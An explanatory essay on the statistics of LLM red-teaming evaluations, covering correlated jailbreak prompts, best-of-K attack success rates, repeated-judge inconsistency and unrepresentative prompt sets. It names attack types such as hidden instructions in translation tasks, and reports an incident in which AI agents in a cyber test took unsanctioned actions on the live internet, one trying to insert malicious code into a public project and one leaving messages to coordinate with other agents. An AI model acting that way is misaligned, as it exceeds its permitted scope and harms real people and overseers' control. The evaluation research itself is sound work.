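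One group of related prompts can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 instructions are about bombs. If those 24 always failed or passed together, and the other 496 were independent of them and of one another, the effective sample size would be about 252, even though the group makes up less than 5% of the set. With a correlation of 0.5 inside the group, it would be about 340.

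The ratios in Miller's table imply values of *r* of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Values were much higher in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions on the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91. The full set of questions was only as informative as about 130 independent ones, and accounting for the correlation widened the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

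### Inferring clusters from the text

Many prompt sets don't list their clusters. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the clusters from the text. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

They used the Hopkins statistic to measure how strongly the prompts clump. It compares the distances from randomly placed points to the nearest prompt with the distances from randomly chosen prompts to the nearest other prompt. The statistic is the sum of the distances from the random points divided by the sum of all the distances. Evenly scattered prompts give about 0.5. When prompts clump, each is close to another prompt but most random points are far from all of them, so the value approaches 1.

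| Prompt set | Prompts | Hopkins statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Garak: instructions hidden in a text to translate | 64 | 0.880 |
| Garak: requests to repeat a word forever | 36 | 0.814 |
| Garak: requests for control codes that disrupt a terminal | 58 | 0.756 |
| Garak: code requests that may yield non-existent JavaScript packages | 64 | 0.726 |
| HarmBench: requests with added context | 100 | 0.662 |
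| HarmBench: standard requests | 200 | 0.632 |
| HarmBench: copyright | 100 | 0.609 |
| MMLU: world history questions | 268 | 0.896 |
| GSM8K: school maths problems | 8,792 | 0.707 |
| GPQA: difficult science questions | 448 | 0.653 |

Garak is a program that scans language models for weaknesses, and each of its prompt sets is built around one kind of attack, so its high values are expected. The values near 0.6 are harder to interpret. Real sentences never spread evenly over all the positions an embedding could take, so almost any collection of text should score above 0.5. The copyright requests have the lowest value in the study, yet Llewellyn and colleagues list them among the sets with the most clearly separated groups in their plots. A random sample from a traffic log full of duplicate prompts would also score high, even though its results would be independent.

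To estimate failure rates, Llewellyn and colleagues combined the embeddings with the test results in a Bayesian model, which works as follows:

1. It considers many possible numbers of clusters, starting from a broad guess centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. For each number, it groups the most similar prompts together.
3. It assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same probability of a successful attack, and estimates that probability from the results.
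4. It gives more weight to the numbers of clusters that make the observed results more probable.
5. It averages the success probabilities over the clusters and counts each cluster equally.

They tested the method on the four Garak sets with two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, and ran every prompt 25 times. They concluded that treating all prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

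That factor is the number of prompts divided by the number of inferred clusters. It measures the lost information correctly only if *r* = 1, meaning that further prompts in a cluster add nothing. In the example with 20 clusters of ten, dividing prompts by clusters gives an overcount of 10, while the design effect with *r* = 0.3 is 3.7. If prompts within the inferred clusters agree only partly, the range of 1.3 to 5.6 is too high. The researchers assume equal success probabilities within a cluster, which rules out partial agreement, and they suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

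Giving each cluster equal weight changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts are variants of one attack that never works, and the other ten are unrelated attacks that each work half the time. The average over prompts is 5%, and the average over the 11 clusters is about 45%. Either can be correct, depending on which attacks the evaluator wants the rate to represent. An evaluator who cares about the variety of possible attacks might prefer 45%, but one who expects attackers to favour the common kind would not.

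In the study, the comparison between models depended on whether and how the prompts were clustered. The simple average put the success rate of the control-code attacks at 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. With clusters inferred from the embeddings, the rates were 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled clusters, they were 20% and 23%, so Pythia had the higher rate.

The new intervals were also narrower than the simple ones in all eight combinations of model and attack set. For the control-code attacks on Mamba, the simple interval was 22% to 40% and the new one was 24% to 28%. The new intervals are narrower, even though the method finds fewer independent samples, because the model averages over the clusters in the test and doesn't treat them as a sample from a larger population. They therefore describe only those clusters, much as the 1.0-point margin in the previous section described only 100 fixed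 prompts. A claim about new kinds of attack would need a wider interval.

Pythia and Mamba have 2.8 billion parameters each, very small by 2026 standards. The results may not carry over to larger models with extensive safety training.

### Whether similar prompts fail together

The correction works only if prompts with similar text tend to fail together. Llewellyn and colleagues found some evidence of this when predicting results on held-out prompts, where their model's errors were 4% to 73% smaller than those of methods without clusters. But the improvement wasn't consistently larger where the text clumped more. On Mamba, errors were 73% smaller for the control-code attacks, which had a Hopkins statistic of 0.756, and only 4% smaller for the hidden instructions, which clumped more strongly at 0.880.

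Neuwinger and colleagues provide a more direct test on larger open models. A template in their study is one request in one language and one wording, with blanks for the harmful words, and most templates have five variants with different words in the blanks. The models had no randomness in their answers, so the variants of a template could get different results only because of the different words. If variants failed independently, at the average rate for their language, a model would almost never fail on all variants of a template. The observed shares were much higher, as these results for requests from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, show:

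| Model | Templates where some variants failed | Templates where all failed | All failed, expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 20.0% | 5.8% | 0.14% |
| Apertus-8B | 17.3% | 3.6% | 0.06% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 18.5% | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.8% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.7% | 0.00% |

The table rules out independence, but it also shows that variants of one template often get different results. Templates with mixed results produced 60% of all unsafe answers from Apertus-70B, and a larger share for the other models. With only one variant per template, 14.4% of the templates would have counted as broken for Apertus-70B, compared with 25.8% when all variants were used. With five variants per template, the figure would have been about 54% if their results were independent and 14.4% if they always agreed.

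These shares allow a rough estimate of *r*. When a template with five variants has mixed results, four of its ten pairs of variants disagree if the results split 4–1, and six disagree if they split 3–2. Comparing the total disagreement with that expected from unrelated prompts puts *r* between about 0.3 and 0.7 for the five models in the table. The same calculation for the HarmBench requests gives roughly 0.1 to 0.5. An assumed correlation of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for variants of this kind, though the true value could be about twice as high.

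A paraphrase can also give a different result from the original prompt. On the WildGuardMix requests, Apertus-70B failed 15.4% of the time with reworded templates and 11.7% with the main wording. Neuwinger and colleagues explain that these requests often come inside an elaborate frame, which a paraphrase changes. HarmBench requests are mostly direct, and rewording them didn't raise the failure rate in the same way.

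An estimate of *r* from one model may not fit another. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small, one-billion-parameter models to see whether models with the same training data are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. When two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, they had the same most effective jailbreak template in only 27% of pairs. When they shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of examples in later training, the figure was 67%. The prompts were the same throughout, so their text alone can't determine which groups of prompts a given model will fail on.

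Evaluators could instead run a pilot test on the new model to estimate *r*. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small for this purpose.

### Dependence that tests miss

If nobody recorded how the prompts came about, an evaluator might look for dependence in the results. Berk and Freedman used two simulations to show how this can fail. In both, a probation officer decides case by case whether to cite an offender for breaking the rules, and earlier decisions affect later ones. A researcher sees 17 citations in 100 cases, assumes independence and computes a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83 / 100) = 0.038.

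In one simulation, an offender's chance of being cited is 50% if the previous offender was cited and 10% otherwise. The true standard error is 0.058, about 50% larger than the one computed by assuming independence. An alert researcher could notice the problem because consecutive results have a correlation of about 0.40.

In the other simulation, the officer compares the new offender with one of the last four cases, which the program picks at random. The chance of a citation is 50% if that earlier case led to one and 10% otherwise. The true standard error is 0.062, slightly larger than before, but the correlation between neighbouring results is now only about 0.12. In 100 independent results, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.10 in either direction, so a test for dependence would usually find nothing. Berk and Freedman conclude that a researcher who doesn't already know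 the process is unlikely to discover it.

Red-teamers may work in a similar way. Someone who has just written four attacks may model the next on any of them, especially one that succeeded. The resulting prompts can share a trick but little text, and the results need not show an obvious pattern. More data may not solve the problem, because a writer can draw on any earlier attack, not just the last four, and can change habits along the way.

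Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. If two people write 100 prompts each and *r* is only 0.02, the design effect is about 3, and the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The margin of error on a 6% failure rate is then 5.7 percentage points instead of 3.3. Two writers are too few to estimate *r* reliably, since a difference between their failure rates could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need prompts from more writers and a record of who wrote each one.

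## Repeated attempts on the same prompt

An evaluator who can't get more prompts can run each existing prompt several times, but then has to choose how to count failures. If the model fails in two of ten attempts at a prompt, that prompt could count as a 20% failure, or as a complete failure because an attacker needs only one success. Published attack success rates use both methods, often under the same name.

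### What varies between attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attempt into three steps. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge labels the answer. Each step can be random. If the evaluator keeps the prompt fixed, only the answer and the label can vary.

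Turning off a model's random choice of words doesn't always make its answers identical. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Haiku 4.5's answers were identical 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%.

Repeated attempts on one prompt can be independent, like tosses of a biased coin. In the earlier example with ten troublesome prompts in 100, an analyst who knows which prompt is running learns nothing about the second result from the first. But if the analyst knows only that the prompt was picked at random, a first failure shows that it is one of the ten, and the chance of a second failure rises from 6% to 60%. Attempts that are independent given the prompt are therefore dependent across the data set, which is why pooling all 1,000 attempts gave the wrong margin of error.

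Even given the prompt, attempts may not be independent, because one attempt can affect later ones. A provider may store an answer and return it when the same prompt arrives again, or block an account after several suspicious requests. An AI agent may find files that an earlier run left behind.

### One-shot and best-of-K rates

The one-shot rate is the expected share of prompts that produce a failure in a single attempt. The best-of-K rate is the expected share that produce at least one failure in K attempts.

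For a single prompt, the two are easy to relate. If the prompt fails with probability *p*, it passes one attempt with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it passes all K with probability (1 − *p*)^K. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^K

For a whole set, the best-of-K rate is the average of this expression over the prompts. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives a different answer unless all prompts are equally likely to fail. These three systems have the same one-shot rate:

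| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt fails 10% of the time | Half fail 20% of the time, half never | A tenth always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

The first and last systems are the extremes. As *p* rises, 1 − (1 − *p*)^K climbs steeply and then flattens, so spreading the failure probabilities around the same average can only lower the best-of-K rate. A one-shot rate of 10% therefore implies only that the best-of-10 rate is between 10% and 65%.

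VentureBeat reported that coding attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance per attempt and the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others, although similarity between attempts could also explain the shortfall.

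The right rate also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request and tries it ten times has a 65% chance of success against the first system in the table and 10% against the last. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can try ten different requests picked at random. Each attempt then has an independent 10% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 65% against all three systems. Feng and colleagues derive separate formulas for these two attackers.

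An evaluator with *n* attempts on each prompt can estimate the best-of-K rate for any K up to *n*. If *c* of the attempts failed, the estimate for that prompt is the chance that K attempts picked at random from the *n* include at least one failure. With three failures in 20 attempts, the best-of-5 estimate is 60%. Substituting the observed 15% for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^K gives 56%. This method underestimates the rate on average, because errors in the estimate of *p* lower the result just as real variation in *p* does. For K greater than *n*, the evaluator must also assume something about how failure probabilities vary.

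A best-of-K interval treats each prompt as one result, regardless of how many attempts it gets. If 100 prompts each get ten attempts and 65 prompts fail at least once, the sample size is 100, not 1,000. The margin of error when generalizing to a wider class of prompts is about 9 points.

### A best-of-392 rate beside a one-shot rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others mixed the two rates. Huang and colleagues reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method, and concluded that the new one was more effective.

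For each request, the new method collected eight answers under each of 49 configurations of the model, or 392 answers. A scoring model selected the most promising answer, and a separate judge classified it as a success or failure. The new method's 89% is therefore in effect a best-of-392 rate. The established method's 31% is based on a single answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

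The new method may still be better, but this comparison can't show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 attempts as well, using the intermediate versions of the attack that method already generates.

They also reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under every configuration. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% in all but the most random configurations, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the answers became more varied. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts. Changing a real model's settings therefore produced the same kind of difference as the one between the table's columns.

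In a second experiment, they tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 prompts from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each prompt 50 times without a jailbreak, with the model set to give highly varied answers. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% in the original study, also with about 50 attempts, and most were below 60% on this model.

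The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Both figures are also hard to interpret as measures of danger, because the 160 prompts include harmless ones such as the request for dating-app tips. But the experiment supports the view that anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak should also report the success rate of K plain repetitions.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these numbers don't measure how easily a 2026 model fails. But the same counting problem would arise with any model whose answers to the same prompt vary.

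Papers also define "top-1" differently. Some use it for the success rate when each request gets its own most successful attack, and others for the success rate of the single attack that works on the most requests. If one attack works on half the requests and another works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

Under the second definition, choosing the attack with the highest measured success rate also biases the estimate upward. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and an evaluator tries them all on 100 prompts with independent results, the highest measured rate will be about 16% on average. To remove the bias, the evaluator has to test the chosen attack on new prompts.

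### Predicting large K from small K

Determined attackers can make thousands of attempts, but running thousands on every prompt is expensive. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict best-of-K rates for large K from about 100 attempts per prompt. (They write N for K.)

SABER assumes that each prompt has a fixed failure probability *p*, that attempts on the same prompt are independent, and that *p* follows a Beta distribution across prompts. This is a distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. Its average, α/(α + β), is the one-shot rate. When α is small, many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero.

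The share of prompts that survive K attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^K over this curve. When K is large, only prompts with *p* near zero are likely to survive, so the shape of the curve near zero determines the result. For a Beta distribution, the average works out to approximately

surviving share ≈ *C* × K^(−α)

where *C* depends on α and β but not on K. Each tenfold increase in K therefore multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−α). One passage of the paper gets this backwards and associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, but the formula implies slow growth.

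The prediction then takes three steps:

1. The evaluator runs each prompt *n* times and counts the failures.
2. The evaluator finds the α and β that make those counts most probable.
3. The evaluator takes the share of prompts that survived *n* attempts and multiplies it by (*n*/K)^α.

Suppose 63% of prompts have failed at least once after 100 attempts and α is 0.16. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the 37% that have not failed by 0.1^0.16, or 0.69, which leaves 26%, so the predicted best-of-1000 rate is 74%.

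To check the method, Feng and colleagues ran 159 HarmBench requests 10,000 times each on all 12 combinations of three automated attackers, two target models and two judges. This gave them nearly exact best-of-1000 rates, which they then tried to predict from a sample of 100 attempts per request. SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and results table, although the introduction gives 1.25. The largest average error for any combination was about 6 points.

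The simple alternative, which puts each prompt's observed failure rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^K, was off by 12.04 points. It estimates a failure probability of zero for every prompt that passed all 100 attempts, even though a prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of passing 100.

The experiment also shows that the order of attackers ranked by one-shot success rate can reverse with repeated attempts. For two attackers scored by the same judge against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted curves imply one-shot rates of about 27% and 15%. After 15 attempts the second attacker was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

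The evidence for the Beta distribution is weaker than the evidence for the predictions. In tests of fit, nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to an excess of requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. A pass means only that data on 159 requests did not clearly contradict the Beta distribution. Other distributions could fit equally well but differ near zero, where there are few failures to tell them apart and where the prediction for large K is most sensitive to the distribution's shape.

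Prompts that never fail are the clearest problem for SABER. It models failure probabilities with a Beta distribution, which gives no weight to a probability of exactly zero, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually fail. If a filter always blocks the same fifth of the prompts, the true rate levels off at 80%. Feng and colleagues offer an extended formula with a separate share for unbreakable prompts, but 100 attempts can hardly distinguish these from prompts that fail very rarely. The same difficulty affects all extrapolation to rare failures.

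The fitted α and β are also specific to one set of requests, one attacker, one model and one judge. The study used a single benchmark and no costly frontier models, and its errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

The simplest version of SABER's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in α and treats the share that failed within the first *n* attempts as exact. If the 159 requests were a random sample from a wider class, a 63% share would have a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, which the interval omits.

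In a simulation of the method with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. Making more attempts on fewer prompts gave a less precise estimate.

### Successes that don't repeat

A jailbreak that works once may not work again. Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a prompt as a success only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" *k* times in a row. Across four kinds of attack on five open models, requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

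A single verdict per prompt is a fair estimate of how often the judge would label one attempt harmful, so they go too far in describing the single-verdict rate as inflated. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row changes the quantity being estimated and lowers the rate, whereas best-of-K raises it. For a prompt with independent verdicts, each with a 50% chance of being harmful, the best-of-10 rate is 99.9% and the ten-in-a-row rate is 0.1%. The best-of-10 rate matters to someone who needs one answer, and the ten-in-a-row rate to someone who needs a jailbreak to work every time.

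The drop also has a narrower cause than the study's opening suggests. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge, success rates were the same for one verdict and ten. The decline therefore came from inconsistency in the judge's verdicts, and doesn't show that the target models resisted on later attempts. A random judge also distorts best-of-K rates. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 100 attempts for 63% of the prompts that never produced a harmful answer.

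When an attack searches for a prompt that works, reporting the success that ended the search inflates the success rate. If each of hundreds of candidate prompts has a 5% chance of a harmful verdict, the search will almost certainly find a "successful" one, but that prompt will succeed again only 5% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 candidates in one attack, which stopped at the first to pass. When they required ten harmful verdicts before accepting a candidate, the rate of ten harmful verdicts in a row in the later evaluation rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

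The precision of these figures is unclear because the paper gives conflicting sample sizes. It attributes large swings to a test set of ten prompts, where a single changed result moves the rate by ten points, but it bases its intervals on 1,000 prompts with five runs each. It also says the prompts are a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. For a rate of 80%, the paper's Wilson formula gives an interval of 79% to 81% with 5,000 results (five runs of 1,000 prompts) and 67% to 89% with 50 (five runs of ten prompts). Even the wider interval treats five runs of the same prompt as independent evidence about prompts. The study covers only small judges and open models with relatively limited safety training.

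### Attackers who learn and tests that stop early

Feng and colleagues treat K parallel attempts as equivalent to K sequential ones. This is correct if the attacker doesn't use the results of earlier attempts. Many attackers, both human and automated, do use them, and some of the attacks that Monteuuis and colleagues tested revise each attempt based on the last response.

With a learning attacker there is no single *p*. The analyst needs the chance of success at each attempt given that all earlier ones failed. If this chance is *h*₁ at the first attempt, *h*₂ at the second and so on, the best-of-K rate for the prompt is

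1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_K)

Suppose the chance starts at 2% and rises by two points with each attempt, reaching 20% at the tenth. The best-of-10 rate is 69%. An evaluator who measured 2% on first attempts and assumed independence would predict 18%.

Results combined across prompts can hide this learning. Attacks tend to succeed on the easiest prompts first, so the remaining prompts are harder and the success rate falls, even if the attacker learns nothing. In the table's middle system, the first attempt succeeds on 10% of prompts, but the second succeeds on only 8.9% of the remaining ones. An attacker who learns at the right pace could cancel this decline, and the combined results would look like independent attempts with a constant *p*. To detect the learning, the evaluator needs a record of each prompt's attempts, and preferably a comparison with an attacker who ignores earlier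 responses.

To save money, many evaluators stop testing a prompt after its first failure. This doesn't affect the best-of-K rate, which depends only on whether each prompt fails at least once, but it can badly distort the one-shot rate. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 prompts on the system where a tenth always fail, with at most ten attempts each. The ten failing prompts stop after one attempt and the other 90 use all ten. The evaluator counts ten failures in 910 attempts, or 1.1%, when the one-shot rate is 10%. Counting only first attempts gives the correct figure.

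Stopping at the first failure can also push a rate up. If a tester runs a single prompt until it fails and reports one failure divided by the number of attempts, the reported rate for a prompt with a true failure rate of 10% will average 26%. Readers need to know the stopping rule as well as the numbers of failures and attempts.

### Counting runs or actions

A single run of an AI agent can contain several failures, so evaluators have to decide what to count. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations.

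Agents in the security test had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI was using seven models to compare an existing network with a new one. It turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The instructions didn't explain how agents were allowed to use the open internet.

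In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. Its counts allow several different rates:

| What is counted | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 19 in 122 | 0.16 per run |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| The same, Anthropic's Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
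| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The same, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

Something went wrong in 8.2% of runs. Counting the 19 actions as 19 separate failed tests would wrongly give a failure rate of 15.6%, nearly double that share. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, and an agent that has left its assigned task once may well do so again in the same run. The 8.2% rate is correctly based on runs, but it averages over seven models and depends on how many runs each one got.

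The simple formula gives an interval of 3.3% to 13.1% around the 8.2%, but it assumes that the 122 runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 cases were "not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. The number of independent departures from the rules could therefore be much smaller than ten.

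The conditions also varied, because a mistake in the instructions for some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. Agents misbehaved in correctly configured runs too. Their behaviour also affected when the count ended, since AISI terminated all runs within an hour of a security alert that one agent had triggered. If those runs had continued, the agents might have added to the 19 actions even if no new runs had started.

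## Representativeness of the prompts

Extra attempts and corrections for near-copies can make an interval more accurate for the population that the prompts came from, but they don't help if that population is the wrong one. A prompt set is representative of a given population if the kinds of request that affect the failure rate appear in about the same proportions in both. The same 500 prompts could represent what schoolteachers ask a model but badly misrepresent what fraudsters ask it.

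A large prompt set can be unrepresentative, since 10,000 prompts from one red-teamer still reflect one person's ideas. A diverse set with ten prompts on each of ten topics can also be unrepresentative, because every topic counts for 10% of the rate even if one accounts for half of real requests. Even independently drawn prompts can be unrepresentative if they come from last year's requests and the question is about this year's. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists separate statistical conditions for a valid test: the items should be independent draws from one distribution or at least a representative sample, there should be enough of them, and the test set should be independent of the test-takers.

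Random sampling makes a set representative, apart from chance error, even if nobody knows which features of a request matter. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the pot is well stirred, whatever its size.

### How researchers built the prompt sets

According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, AdvBench's 50 hand-written instructions were extended using Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a chatbot without the usual training to refuse. The model was given five randomly chosen examples each time, but the set was not sampled from requests people had actually made. It reflects one open model's imitations of instructions written by a few researchers.

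Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 55 were written for the benchmark, 27 came from HarmBench and a related competition, and 18 came from AdvBench. The requests fall into ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. *JailbreakBench* calls them "a representative set of behaviors" that covers a broad spectrum of misuse, which is a claim about diversity. To be statistically representative, the set would have to contain each category in the same proportion as some population of requests, and the usage policies don't give those proportions.

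Later sets use similar methods. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) describes BAD-ACTS, a set of harmful actions for AI agents. Its creators asked two language models for actions similar to a hand-written example, removed duplicates and poor suggestions, and edited the rest to suit their software. This probably improved the items, but it also means that each action's chance of entering the set is unknown.

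For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), researchers had an uncensored model write harmful questions in ten categories and answer them, and kept 1,357 of the answers. They then randomly sampled 400 of these for people to check. Because the sample was drawn only from the 1,357, it supports conclusions about that data set but not about harmful text in general.

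ToxicChat is closer to real usage. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which took jailbreaks from it, describes it as 10,165 entries based on what people typed into an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna. But people who try a research demo may ask for different things than customers of a commercial product.

None of these sets is a probability sample of the harmful requests that people make. Random sampling is uncommon in other benchmarks too. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used it for at least some items and 7.0% used nothing else. More than half used targeted sampling, in which researchers define a range of tasks and deliberately choose items from it. Convenience samples were the only source of items for 12.3%. It is unclear how many more used them in part, because the review gives 27.0% as the additional share in one passage and as the total share that used any convenience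 sampling in another.

Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam for students without calculators, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

### Too few prompts, and some that aren't harmful

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report that commonly used jailbreak sets typically contain 100 to 500 prompts. Many researchers test only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues cite studies with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that researchers often document how they chose the prompts poorly or not at all. Some researchers pick the harder prompts, which changes the measured rate as well as its precision.

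With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the 95% interval is 41.7% to 58.3%. The uncertainty about real-world robustness is probably much larger, because real prompts may not resemble the benchmark's. AdvBench and similar sets consist mainly of short, repetitive, single-message requests in English.

Beyer and colleagues call for larger prompt sets. A larger set would narrow the confidence interval, but it would make the rate more representative only if the new prompts came from a better source. They also want jailbreak sets to include only content that most or all developers consider harmful. AdvBench, for instance, has questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Leaving out such questions makes comparisons between developers fairer, but the resulting rate no longer covers contested requests.

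Some sets contain prompts that don't belong to the population. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the published set of 160 "harmful" prompts because models seemed to fail on it so often. Even without a jailbreak, the reported success rate ranged from 31% to 52% across models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. The adult-content category includes the question about dating apps, as well as requests to explain how paid subscriptions to adult websites work and how adult-content creators manage their online presence. Answering these would not violate any reasonable reading of the developers' policies.

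The audit also covered the ten prompts about political activities, a category in which the original study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of these prompts and clearly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that answered only the two allowed prompts would have a "failure" rate of 20% in this category. Others might classify the borderline prompts differently, but a rate above 80% can't be right unless most of those prompts count as violations.

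### The error of a non-random sample

Meng's paper gives an exact formula for the error of any sample, random or not. Suppose a log contains *N* requests and an evaluator tests *n* of them, a fraction *f* = *n*/*N*. For each request in the log, let *R* be 1 if the evaluator selects it and 0 otherwise, and let *G* be 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. The observed failure rate is the average of *R* × *G* over the whole log, divided by the average of *R*, which is *f*. Subtracting the true rate, the average of *G*, gives

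observed rate − true rate = Cov(*R*, *G*) / *f*

A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). With *ρ* for the correlation and *σ* for the standard deviation of *G*, the error becomes

observed rate − true rate = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The three factors measure how strongly selection correlates with failure, how little of the population the evaluator tested, and how much the results vary. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it requires no assumptions about probability, but the labels must be correct.

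Suppose an evaluator tests 500 requests from a log of 1,000,000, the true failure rate is 6%, and the correlation between selection and failure is 0.01:

√((1 − *f*)/*f*) = √(0.9995/0.0005) ≈ 44.7

*σ* = √(0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.237

error = 0.01 × 44.7 × 0.237 ≈ 0.106

The observed rate is about 17%, nearly three times the true rate of 6%. The simple formula gives an interval of 13.4% to 19.9%, which is well above the true rate.

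Meng also calculates an effective sample size, here meaning the size of a simple random sample with the same typical error. It is approximately

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*² = (1/1,999) × 10,000 ≈ 5

So the estimate from the 500 selected prompts is only as accurate as one from five random prompts. For related prompts, the effective sample size was smaller because chance error was larger, and an evaluator could widen the interval to account for that error. Here, bias centres the interval on the wrong value.

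A correlation of 0.01 is large for this log. Random selection would typically produce a correlation of about 0.001 in either direction. The correlation can range only from −0.0057, where none of the 500 selected requests are failures, to 0.089, where all of them are. At 0.01, the evaluator selects 83 of the 60,000 requests that fail and 417 of the 940,000 that don't, so a failing request is 3.1 times as likely to be selected as one that doesn't fail. Red-teamers looking for failures could easily favor them more strongly than that.

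In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. Meng estimated the correlation between voting for Trump and reporting a choice at about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

Meng uses the formula to derive a "law of large populations", under which the error, relative to that of a random sample, grows with the square root of the population size if the correlation stays the same. For prompt sets, it makes more sense to hold the selector's preference constant. If failing requests are 3.1 times as likely to enter the test, the observed rate will be about 17% whether the log contains a million requests or a billion. Testing 5,000 requests instead of 500 leaves the effective sample size at five but narrows the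 interval to between 15.6% and 17.6%. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

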